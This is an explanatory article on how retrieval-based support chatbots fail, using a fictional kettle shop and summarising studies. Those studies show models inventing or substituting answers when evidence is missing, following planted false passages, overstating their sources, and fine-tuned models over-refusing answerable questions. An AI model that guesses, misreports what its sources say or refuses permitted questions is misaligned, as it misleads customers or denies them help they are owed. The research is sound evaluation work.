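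The Pellow Kettles calculation assumed that the search finds the right passage for 91% of covered questions. Replacing 91% with 0.81, loosely treated as a share of questions, lowers the number of correct answers per 1,000 questions from 692 to about 616. Using 0.67 lowers it to about 509.

Worse search results did not always lead to worse answers. On the conversation questions, switching from BM25 to E5 raised the information score from 0.55 to 0.67, but GPT-4o's score for factual agreement with the reference answers rose only from 0.76 to 0.77. Wix's help centre is public, so the model may have learned much of it in training and used that knowledge to fill gaps in the search results.

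Some systems search more than once. The agent in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* sends three to five differently worded queries for each support case, fetches the full text of the articles they return, and picks out passages to quote. A program then rejects any quotation that isn't word for word. Using several queries helps when the customer's wording was the problem, but it can't find the Falmouth rule because nobody wrote it down.

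### Why the wrong article comes first

Nearly identical articles are a common cause of wrong matches. Suppose Pellow has a descaling article for each of its three kettles, and the articles differ only in the model number and the amount of citric acid. Their vectors will be almost the same, and keyword search can't distinguish them either if the customer writes "how do I descale my kettle". The same happens with delivery rules for different countries, and with the old and new versions of a policy.

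Legal documents are an extreme case, because one contract often repeats whole clauses of another. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) measures the share of retrieved chunks that come from a document other than the one holding the answer. It found that standard search favoured text that resembled the question but came from the wrong agreement. In customer support, if the company's records show which product a customer owns or which country they live in, a filter can exclude articles for other products or countries before the search scores anything.

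*TSG Suggester* (2026), a study of troubleshooting guides for cloud services, also treats near-duplicates as a maintenance fault. An engineer who finds one guide of a pair can't tell that the other exists and may be more current, so the system flags such pairs for merging or rewriting. When the study added captions for the images in the guides, the share of searches with the right guide in the top five fell by 22.64 points. Generic captions made the vectors vaguer without helping to tell one guide from another. An owner rescuing facts that exist only in pictures should therefore type out the facts themselves, such as the figures in a photographed leaflet, because a caption like "diagram of a kettle" may make matching worse.

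Splitting articles can also separate a rule from the words that limit it. Suppose Pellow adds a section headed "Sale items from the Falmouth shop" to its Returns article, and the split falls just after the heading. The next chunk begins "You can exchange it within 14 days, but we can't give refunds" and contains neither "sale" nor "Falmouth". It will probably rank below the general rule when a Falmouth customer asks, and it may be retrieved when an online customer asks about exchanges.

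To prevent this, the system in *Three Sides of Retrieval* adds a "breadcrumb", normally the trail of headings above the text, to each chunk. Labels can also help after the search. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) found that adding the file name and chunk number to the prompt helped the model extract the right information. They also note that chunks that are too small can't answer some questions, while chunks that are too long bring in irrelevant text.

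The customer's wording can also cause a wrong match. "My kettle died" shares only one useful word with "a kettle that develops a fault", but embeddings are supposed to match them anyway. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested how well embeddings do this. They had a language model rewrite questions from four public collections to be less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also made versions with typing errors, and versions that software had translated into Afrikaans and back. They then searched with the original and altered questions, using two embedding models, Contriever and ModernBERT Embed.

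On average, recall (a score for how well the top five passages contained the answer) fell by 16.7% with Contriever and 13.3% with ModernBERT Embed. Translation lowered recall by 19.6%, typing errors by 18.5% and politeness by only 6.5%. The largest single drop was 40%, when Contriever searched with informal versions of questions from Bing's search logs.

A business would probably see smaller losses than these today. Both embedding models are from 2024 or earlier, and some of the alterations changed more than a question's style. In one question, translation changed the name of a ship from HMS Blankney to HMS Blankey, which would make the right article hard for a person to find too. Still, human reviewers judged that about 95% of a sample of 250 altered questions kept their original answers.

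The right passages mostly moved down the list rather than dropping out of it. With typing errors, Contriever's recall fell by 22.2% for the top five results but by 12.0% for the top 100. Re-ranking can move these passages back up, because another model reads the question together with each of the leading candidates and reorders them. The embedding search can't do this because it computes the question's vector and the passage's vector separately. Re-ranking improved recall by 16.6% on altered questions and by 7.4% on the originals, but recall was still lower on the altered questions.

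Cao and colleagues also tried having a language model write an imaginary answer to each question and searching with that. With ModernBERT Embed, results improved by 2.6% on most kinds of altered question but fell by 11% on translated questions and 5.4% on the originals.

Changes in wording affected the search more than the language models. On one collection of questions about people, places and works, altered wording lowered the accuracy of the full systems by 22.5%, and that of the same models answering without search by 10.8%.

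Vague questions are harder to repair. "How long does it take?" could be about delivery, a refund or descaling, and Pellow has an article near each of those topics. Barnett and colleagues met this problem with a tutoring bot at Deakin University in Australia, where students typed things like "Explain this concept further." They had a language model use the earlier conversation to rewrite each question before the search ran.

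Barnett and colleagues describe rewriting as making the question more general, which carries its own risk. Reducing the Falmouth question to "kettle returns policy" would delete the details that make Returns the wrong article. A bot can also ask the customer what they mean.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Barnett and colleagues identified seven ways these systems can fail, based on three of their own projects, including a test on 1,000 biomedical questions. The answer may be absent from the documents, rank too low for the search to return it, or be lost when the software trims the results to fit the prompt. If the answer does reach the model, the model may fail to extract it, ignore the requested format, reply at the wrong level of detail or leave part of the answer out. The list does not include the case where a passage gives a clear answer that is wrong for the customer.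 The closest point is that questions related to the documents, but not answered by them, could lead a system to answer anyway.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separated the two situations. The experiment used 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, a set whose questions usually require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. Setiawan put the same questions to the same models with four different sets of five passages:

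- **Supportive.** All five passages contain or help to establish the answer. Each question had only one or two such passages, so they repeat.
- **Degraded.** Three supportive passages and two that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- **Missing.** Five highly ranked passages that lack the answer.
- **Misleading.** Four passages that lack the answer, and one supportive passage in which software has replaced the right answer with a wrong one of the same type.

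In one misleading passage, for example, Jaime Jarrín took office as President of India instead of Ram Nath Kovind. The software could make a clean replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions, and the comparison between missing and misleading passages uses only those. A model should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and decline in the other two.

The three models were Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Setiawan tested each model under five policies, all of which required it to answer only from the passages. The simplest policy had no other instructions. Another also told the model to decline if the passages lacked enough information, and a third added to both instructions a request to reason step by step about whether the passages were sufficient.

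The other two policies had the model answer the question again without any passages. In the conflict check, the system declined to answer if that unaided answer was confident and disagreed with the answer from the passages. In the contradiction check, it declined if a separate model judged that any passage contradicted the unaided answer.

With an explicit instruction to decline, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when it was misleading. Of the answers given with misleading evidence, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. With misleading evidence, the share of questions answered ranged from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Every model answered more often when the evidence was misleading than when it was missing, on every question set and under every policy.

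The table gives averages over the three models and two question sets. "Good answers withheld" is the share of questions that a model could answer correctly with supportive passages under the explicit instruction but declined to answer under the given policy. It is zero for the explicit instruction by definition.

| Policy | Answers despite misleading passages | Answers with supportive passages | Good answers withheld, supportive | Good answers withheld, degraded |
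|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Told to decline if unsure | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

Setiawan's explanation is that the instruction makes a model check whether the passages contain enough information, and a misleading passage does contain enough. Having the model reason step by step about whether the information was sufficient did little except increase over-refusal. The conflict check cut the answers to misleading questions by about two-thirds, but it also removed half of the good answers, a loss no owner would accept. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as remedies to deploy.

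Both checks depend on the model already knowing the answer, and these models usually didn't. Without passages, they answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly. On HotpotQA, Phi declined 95% of the questions it had to answer without passages, so there was almost nothing to check against. Setiawan confirmed this on one combination, Llama on Natural Questions, by giving the contradiction check the true answer instead of the model's guess. With supportive passages, the share of good answers the check withheld then fell from 30.5% to 1.1%.

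The checks would be close to useless for Pellow. No model has learned the shop's warranty in training, so a model answering without the passages should decline to answer, and the bot would then use the passages regardless. A confident guess would be worse. If the model guessed one year because many kettles have a one-year warranty, the check would reject Pellow's correct two-year article.

Setiawan's figures may overstate or understate how easily models are misled. Some of the edited passages are absurd, such as one in which Indonesia fights Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. Setiawan inspected 200 passages and judged 13% broken in this way, but the models answered slightly more often when those were left out. The models were much easier to mislead on Natural Questions, where most questions need a single fact, than on HotpotQA. Customer support is probably closer to Natural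 Questions, since 73% of the expert answers at Wix relied on a single article.

The missing condition, however, is reassuring. Its passages closely matched the question but lacked the answer, like those a search returns for most coverage gaps, and the models nearly always declined to answer. The Falmouth question falls somewhere between the two conditions, because the Returns article is true but gives a definite answer to a question very similar to the customer's.

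In the Pellow Kettles calculation, 272 of 1,000 questions reached the model without an adequate passage. If the rates from Setiawan's small models applied, the model would answer about 8 of those questions if the passages lacked the answer, and about 113 if the passages pointed to a wrong one.

### Do larger models resist?

Larger models resist misleading passages better, though not completely. As in Setiawan, the system in *BELIEFRAG* ignored irrelevant passages more easily than false ones. It followed the false answer on 25% of questions, compared with 35% to 41% for competing methods.

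In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They first asked each system questions without any documents. Then they supplied a passage with one statement changed to support a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the system switched to that answer on questions it had previously got right. Some prompts told the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. Others let it rely on its own knowledge when the documents contradicted it.

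Every system in the main tests did worse under the strict instruction than under the permissive one. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted error about 20% of the time under the strict instruction and 8% under the permissive one. The rates were about 16% and 6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged about 37% and 25% for open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 still switched on 21% under the strict instruction, and Claude on 19%.

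The strict instruction also didn't help the commercial models when the passages were accurate. Their average accuracy on the trivia questions was practically the same under both instructions. These results favor the permissive wording, but the models already knew the answers to these questions. If asked about a shop's own rules, a model allowed to rely on its own knowledge would mostly be guessing.

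The position of the error in the passage also seems to matter. Under the strict instruction, the 15 systems gave the planted answer on an average of 37% of trivia questions when the false statement came at the end of the passage and about 30% when it was in the middle. A closer check on two models confirmed that the end was worse under that instruction, but found no clear difference between the beginning and the middle.

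Zhou and colleagues found HotpotQA more misleading than the trivia questions, the opposite of Setiawan's result. Setiawan had suggested that a changed fact in HotpotQA often breaks a chain of reasoning, so a model can detect the inconsistency. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a false step can instead lead the model to a false conclusion. The two experiments count different things, since Zhou and colleagues left out questions that a system couldn't answer alone, and neither study tested its explanation directly.

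A bot could also follow the passage but warn the customer that something looks wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, looked for such warnings in five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose 86 professional-level questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then generated documents arguing for a wrong answer.

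When the models had to pick an answer and justify it briefly, only about a third of their responses to these questions and two older test sets pointed out the conflict. GPT-5.4 did so most often. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat services often hide, than in their replies.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as writing a leaflet from the document. The models gave fewer warnings when the false claim was more plausible. Nearly every response to the least plausible documents flagged a problem, compared with about a quarter of responses to the most plausible ones. The experiments used no system prompt, so the models might give more warnings if a chatbot's owner instructed them to point out conflicts.

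*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that misleading passages lowered accuracy and raised the models' confidence in their wrong answers. When every passage was false, the two models it tested became overconfident to a similar degree.

All of these larger models had training data that contradicted the false passage, and they still often failed to detect the error. A model has no training data about the Falmouth sale, and a 30-day refund is an ordinary policy. The only clue in its prompt is that the Returns article counts the 30 days from delivery, and this kettle was not delivered.

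## What the language model does when the articles lack the answer

When a customer asks Pellow's chatbot, "How long does a gift card last?", the language model has only two chunks about other things to work from. It could respond in four ways:

- It declines: "Our help pages don't cover how long gift cards last. I can pass you to a colleague."
- It invents an answer: "Gift cards are valid for 12 months."
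- It denies the premise: "Pellow Kettles doesn't sell gift cards."
- It substitutes something similar: "You have 30 days from delivery," which is the rule for returning a kettle.

Customers can see that something is missing only when the reply declines to answer. The invented 12 months might be right, since many shops use that figure, but nobody at Pellow chose it. A substituted reply can be hard to catch, because anyone who checks the retrieved passages will find the 30 days there.

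### Why the model fills the gap

The model's training text includes gift-card terms from many other shops, so "12 months" is a likely thing for it to write even though Pellow's own terms appear nowhere in that text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model fresh from this first stage of training can hardly avoid such errors. They compare writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. For a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, they show that, roughly,

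error rate when writing ≳ 2 × error rate when sorting

If a fact is arbitrary and absent from the training text, the model has no basis for telling the right answer from the wrong ones. Its error rate when sorting them is about a half, so its error rate when writing an answer is close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues use the example of birthdays, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. How long a Pellow gift card lasts is a similar kind of fact, though it has fewer plausible wrong answers.

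A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no such errors, so later training could in principle teach a model when to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. Developers who tune their models for these tests therefore encourage guessing. People who rate replies during training probably also prefer ones that answer the question.

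Guessing stops paying if wrong answers cost points. If each one costs t/(1 − t), a guess is worthwhile only when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a similar reward in training, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open models with similar rules stated in the prompt. A shop would probably also want to penalize wrong answers, since a wrong promise about a refund costs it more than a hand-off.

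Familiar words in a question may also make the model more likely to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it refuses by default, but that features representing known entities suppress the refusal. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, other researchers found corresponding features in a small open model and confirmed their role by altering them. "Gift card" and "kettle" are familiar terms, but Pellow's rules about them are not, so a question containing these terms could plausibly get an answer when the model should refuse.

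Models sometimes fail to decline even when their internal state indicates that the question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply, on maths problems with a missing condition or another flaw. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information. They did so for 17% to 54% of the flawed problems. In other cases they made up the missing number or kept reasoning until they ran out of space.

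Liu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, it distinguished flawed problems from sound ones with over 80% accuracy for most models. Using that signal to steer a model towards declining raised correct refusals to between 61% and 78% and lowered accuracy on the sound problems by at most 2.5 points. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes the same gap between detecting a flaw and declining to answer, and reports that ordinary reinforcement learning narrows it but does not close it. A missing article in a shop's knowledge base is probably harder to detect than a missing condition in a maths problem, because a question about gift cards makes sense even if no article answers it.

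### Copper horse armor

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested how models behave when a search returns related passages that don't contain the answer. Their knowledge base was the public wiki for Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding items and creatures. They used the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, with 2,642 pages split into 11,612 chunks. They generated 700 questions from those pages and 300 from pages that the wiki's editors created later. Those 300 are unanswerable for a chatbot that has only the old wiki, as questions about gift cards are for Pellow's bot.

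A language model wrote both kinds of question in the same way, opening each with a short scenario about what a player is doing. Another model checked that the old wiki answered the 700 answerable questions but not the 300 unanswerable ones. Thakur and colleagues also read all the unanswerable questions and replaced 21 that mentioned things the game doesn't have, such as steel.

The researchers put the questions to 27 models. For 13 of these, they could switch thinking (written-out reasoning before the reply) on or off, and they tested both settings, which made 40 configurations. The prompts allowed the models to use knowledge from their training, but told them to say they lacked the answer if neither the passages nor that knowledge contained it.

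In one question, a rider asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the game's developers added that armor in July 2025, and the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B declined to answer, noting that the passages listed only those four. Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and so gave 0 points. It then offered the 7 points of golden horse armor, so it both denied the premise and substituted a different item. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without a search but declined when it had the search results.

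The table gives averages over the 40 configurations. The first three columns of figures cover the unanswerable questions, and the last covers the answerable ones. The third column was calculated by subtraction.

| | Declined | Denied the premise | Tried to answer | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| One search, five chunks | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 68.5% |
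| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% | 69.3% |

One search made 38 of the 40 configurations significantly more likely to decline, and none less likely. A list of four armors that omits copper may help a model notice the gap. Even so, the models failed to decline about 44% of the unanswerable questions, despite an explicit instruction to decline such questions.

Some models' training data might have included the newer pages, so Thakur and colleagues checked how often each model answered the 300 questions correctly without a search. GPT-OSS 120B did best, at 19.8%, but its training data ended in June 2024, before any of those pages existed. Its correct answers must have been guesses based on how similar items work.

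### More searching and better searching

In the version with further searches, the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and wrote new queries if they were not. This made 30 of the 40 configurations significantly less likely to decline to answer and none more likely, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than one point. When the knowledge base has no answer, further searches can only return more passages that look like they contain it.

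In one example, GPT-OSS 120B had to list the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the developers added after the cut-off. Without a search, the model invented three. After one search, it correctly declined to answer. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. It wrote that the Magma Cube was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and listed its three sizes. The Sulfur Cube has twelve archetypes, which are unrelated to size.

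Part of the drop may come from the amount of text rather than the follow-up queries. Eleven models declined 56.8% of unanswerable questions with five chunks from a single search, 51.7% with ten chunks and 44.9% with further searches. Thakur and colleagues also tested eight models with fewer chunks. Going from one chunk to five raised average accuracy from about 55% to 70% and lowered the share of unanswerable questions declined from about 58% to 52%, a trade-off many owners would accept. Going from five to ten raised accuracy by less than two points and lowered the share declined by two and a half.

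Improving the search had a similar effect. Twelve models answered the same questions with six kinds of search, each returning five chunks. The accuracy figures below are averages of the models' published scores.

| Search method | Declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (BM25) | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings | 52.2% | 70.6% |
| Both combined | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Combined, with re-ranking | 52.5% | 71.5% |
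| Combined, with query rewriting | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Combined, with re-ranking and rewriting | 49.8% | 71.4% |

With both additions, all 12 models declined less often than with the plain combined search. The differences were small, though, and only three of the 60 comparisons with the combined search were statistically significant. A likely explanation is that a better search finds passages closer to the question, which are also easier to mistake for an answer. That doesn't seem like a reason for Pellow to go back to keyword search, which lost more than four points of accuracy. But an owner who upgrades the search should probably repeat any canary questions.

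The opening scenarios also affected how often the models declined to answer. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the chunks the scenario came from, and these chunks had nothing to do with the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, ten models declined 57.4% of the time instead of 50.9%. Customers often describe their situation before they ask something ("I bought a kettle for my mum, she wants to change it, can she have a gift card instead?"). A test made only of short questions without this background may therefore make a bot look more careful than it is.

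### Size, age and thinking

Pellow can't assume that a larger or newer model will decline more reliably. With one search, the configurations declined between 13.0% and 87.7% of the unanswerable questions. Thakur and colleagues found no significant association between declining and number of parameters across the 20 models with published weights, though the larger models answered more accurately. They found no association with release date across all 27 models either. The test used commercial developers' smaller models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and none of their largest, so the finding may not extend to the largest models.

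Gemma 4 31B had the best balance, declining 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. The results may favour it, because it had also checked the questions, and a smaller Gemma model sorted the replies into declining, denying and answering. But the smaller model's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70 replies.

Models were worse at declining to answer without search results when thinking was turned on. The 13 models that can run with thinking on or off declined 14 points less often on average with thinking on, and in more than half of the lost refusals the model instead denied the question's premise. For example, a model asked about copper horse armor may go through every kind it remembers, not find copper and conclude that it doesn't exist.

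With one search, the average effect of thinking was close to zero, but it varied by model. With thinking on, the six Qwen3 models declined to answer 11.6 percentage points more often on average, and the other seven models 11.6 points less often. Gemma 4 31B, one of those seven, declined 65.0% of the time with thinking on, down from 83.3%.

Some of these findings depend on counting a premise denial as a mistake. After one search, Qwen3.5 models declined 35.1% of the unanswerable questions and Cohere's Command A declined 69.7%. If premise denials also counted as correct, their scores would be nearly equal, at 73.9% and 72.0%. The effect of thinking without a search would disappear, and newer models would look better than older ones. The results for search hold either way.

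Counting denials as mistakes seems right, because a model can't tell from a March 2025 wiki whether an item exists in September, and Pellow's bot can't tell from five articles what the shop sells. Thakur and colleagues didn't tell the models that the game might contain newer items, and they haven't tested whether doing so would reduce denials. Pellow could try adding a line to its prompt such as "The shop may sell things that these articles don't mention."

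### Models trained to decline

Developers have also fine-tuned models (trained them further) specifically to decline questions they can't answer from the articles. Thakur and colleagues tested three, all built on small Qwen2.5 models. Trust-Align 3B declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions after one search, up from 35.7% for its base model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its overall accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. A 7-billion-parameter version had much the same problem.

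After training, both Trust-Align models were about as accurate as the originals on the questions they attempted. The smaller one declined 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which the original model had answered correctly.

Abstain-R1 3B, the third fine-tuned model, declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. It uses its own prompt, and the original model with that prompt declined 75.7% and attempted 75.9%, so much of the improvement came from the prompt. The test put Trust-Align at a disadvantage, because Trust-Align was trained to answer only from retrieved documents and the test also gave credit for answers from knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

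If Pellow's articles cover 800 of 1,000 questions and the Minecraft rates apply, Gemma 4 31B would fail to decline about 33 of the 200 uncovered questions and would attempt about 766 of the 800 covered ones. Trust-Align 3B would fail to decline about 21 and attempt about 349. By choosing Trust-Align 3B, the shop would avoid about 12 bad replies but turn away more than 400 additional customers whose questions the articles answer.

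### When searching makes declining less likely

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that models declined to answer less often when they had access to search, which seems at first to contradict the Minecraft results. The test used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about future events, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or left out essential information, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" referred to the country or the state. Nine models answered with and without a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times.

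Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell only from about 52.7% to 50.2% on average.

The two studies probably disagree about the first search because they used different questions. A question about who will win a future World Cup is clearly unanswerable from its wording, so a model can decline without searching, and search results mainly add distractions. A model can't tell from the wording of a question about copper horse armor that the item is missing from the old Minecraft wiki. Missing articles in customer support look much more like the Minecraft case. Premise denial also means something different in the two studies, since telling a user that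 tigers don't lay eggs is the right reply.

When Xie and colleagues let the model o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while it declined to answer less and less often. Increasing its reasoning effort from low to high raised accuracy by half a point and reduced how often it declined to answer by just over a point.

Xie and colleagues also sorted the retrieved documents for the unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one. Six models declined to answer only 16 to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer, and 89 to 99% of the time when every document indicated there was none. However, only 13 to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated there was no answer, because people seldom write pages about what nobody knows. Help centres have the same bias. Adding ten synthetic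 documents of this kind for each question raised the rate of declining by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search ranked them too low. Pellow has so few articles that the search would probably find a line such as "Email us about gift cards", though writing out the actual terms would take hardly any longer.

Changes to the prompt worked better. Telling the models that declining was an acceptable response raised it from 50.2% to 60.2% on average, and adding examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases.

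Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether the model declines to answer. In a test on GPT-4o-mini, a run of answerable questions made the model less likely to decline an unanswerable one next. A Pellow customer who has just had good answers about delivery and descaling may therefore be more likely to get an invented one about gift cards.

### Questions that the articles answer in part

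Customers often ask several things at once. Someone might write to Pellow, "My kettle has a fault. Is it covered, how long will the repair take, and who pays the postage?" The Warranty article answers only the first question. Most evaluations, including the study by Joren and colleagues that defined sufficient context, would give the whole reply one verdict.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) is a small pilot by one independent researcher, who wrote five scenarios about immigration, studying abroad and software. Each scenario has a three-part question and six versions of the reference material, which cover different combinations of the parts, for a total of 30 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. Mohammadi scored each part of the answers separately, using Haiku as the judge.

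Mohammadi designed many of the cases to elicit unsupported answers. In one, a user moving to Britain asks whether they must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether their family is covered. One version of the material states that the user must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment covers. Nothing in it supports the conclusion that healthcare is free for the whole family, though that conclusion would be easy to draw.

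The basic prompt described the model as an advisory assistant and included the material without instructions for using it. Haiku made an unsupported claim on 71% of the question parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama on 90%. Both also added unsupported claims to about a quarter of the covered parts. Mohammadi then added a short instruction to answer only from the material and to say which parts of the question it didn't cover. The rates on uncovered parts fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

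The 71% and 90% are therefore not good estimates for a working support bot, because its owner will normally have included such an instruction. They show how readily these models use parametric knowledge without one. The drop is consistent with Setiawan's results for missing evidence.

### What the instruction costs

After Mohammadi added the instruction, Haiku withheld answers on none of the covered parts and Llama on 7%. These rates were low partly because the pilot had no search step, so the relevant text was always in the prompt when the material covered a part.

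Thakur and colleagues tried a similar instruction on a sample of their Minecraft questions, giving the models only the top chunk from the search. Nine configurations declined 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33 to 78% of the answerable ones. Under the usual prompt, which let the models use knowledge from their training, they declined 5 to 19% of the answerable ones. The top chunk was the source of the question in only 46% of cases, so a model that followed the strict instruction had to decline many questions whose answers were in the wiki.

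So the instruction mostly turns search failures into over-refusals. In the Pellow calculation, the model would reply "I don't have that information" to the 72 covered questions that the search missed, instead of guessing. That seems like a good trade for a shop, but a worse one for a general-knowledge service, where the guess is more often right.

Most of the mistakes that remained in the pilot were subtler ones that Mohammadi calls strengthening. According to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with a flat "No", as if all of them did. Most programmes require a score of 6.5, according to the material, but a model gave 6.5 as the score needed. Under Pellow's Warranty article, the shop "repairs or replaces" a faulty kettle. A bot that wrote "We'll replace it" would be strengthening the article, and a customer who got the old kettle back with a new switch might reasonably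 complain.

### Graders disagree about the subtle mistakes

Strengthened answers are difficult to count. Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same replies again, and it found many more unsupported additions than Haiku had:

| | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Parts handled correctly, no instruction: Haiku | 54% | 30% |
| Parts handled correctly, no instruction: Llama | 44% | 32% |
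| Parts handled correctly, with instruction: Haiku | 99% | 90% |
| Parts handled correctly, with instruction: Llama | 87% | 81% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition, with instruction: Haiku | 2% | 17% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported addition, with instruction: Llama | 8% | 19% |

Without the instruction, Haiku led Llama by 10 points when Haiku was the judge (95% interval 1 to 19 points). When Sonnet was the judge, Haiku trailed by 2 points (interval 11 behind to 8 ahead), so the two models were indistinguishable. Haiku may have favoured its own replies, but it was also more lenient than Sonnet towards Llama's. Both judges come from the same developer, and Mohammadi hasn't tried one from another.

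Mohammadi also labelled three samples of 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Before the scheme had a category for unsupported additions, the Haiku judge agreed with these labels on 28 of 30 parts. After Mohammadi added one, agreement fell to 18. With clearer rules, Haiku agreed on only 20 and Sonnet on 22. Some of the disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes. People and models can fairly easily decide whether a reply answers a question, but both have trouble deciding whether it slightly overstates the source.

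RAGAS faithfulness, a standard automatic score that measures the share of a reply's statements supported by the retrieved text, did worse. Mohammadi ran it on 20 of the hand-labelled replies, and none got full marks, including the five Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. No cut-off separated the good replies from the bad. The score counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the reference material doesn't contain that statement. An owner who used it to choose between two bots could penalise the one that correctly declines to answer.

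## How a chatbot decides to answer, ask, decline or hand over

A chatbot that declines too often sends customers away, and one that declines too seldom misleads them, so its owner has to choose how sure the bot should be before it answers. The choice depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and declining scores 0. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it is worth on average

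p − (1 − p) · k

The bot should answer only if this is at least zero, which means

p ≥ k/(k + 1)

This is the threshold t in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, but an owner who uses k can start from how bad a mistake would be.

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Lowest chance at which to answer | A Pellow question it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | When does the Falmouth shop open? |
| 4 | 80% | Will my order arrive by Friday? |
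| 9 | 90% | Can I have a refund? |

These values of k are guesses, but an owner can estimate them. If a right answer saves Pellow £4 of staff time and a wrong refund promise costs it a £36 kettle, k is 9. For most people, wrong opening hours mean a short wasted walk, so k is perhaps 1 or 2. If a customer asks whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use, k might be 1,000, and no check described below could show that an answer is reliable enough.

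However, the bot's software has to estimate p or use a substitute for it, which it can do at several points between the question and the reply.

### Checks before the model writes

The cheapest check is a minimum similarity score, which would probably stop the gift-card question but not the Falmouth one.

Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, built a gate that combines several such signals. It declines if the best chunk's re-ranking score is below 0.35 and the retrieved chunks contain less than 30% of the question's main words. For "How long does a gift card last?", Pellow's chunks contain none of the main words, so the gate would probably decline. For the Falmouth question, they contain "return", "kettle" and "shop" but not "sale" or "bought", which is 60%, so the gate lets the question through.

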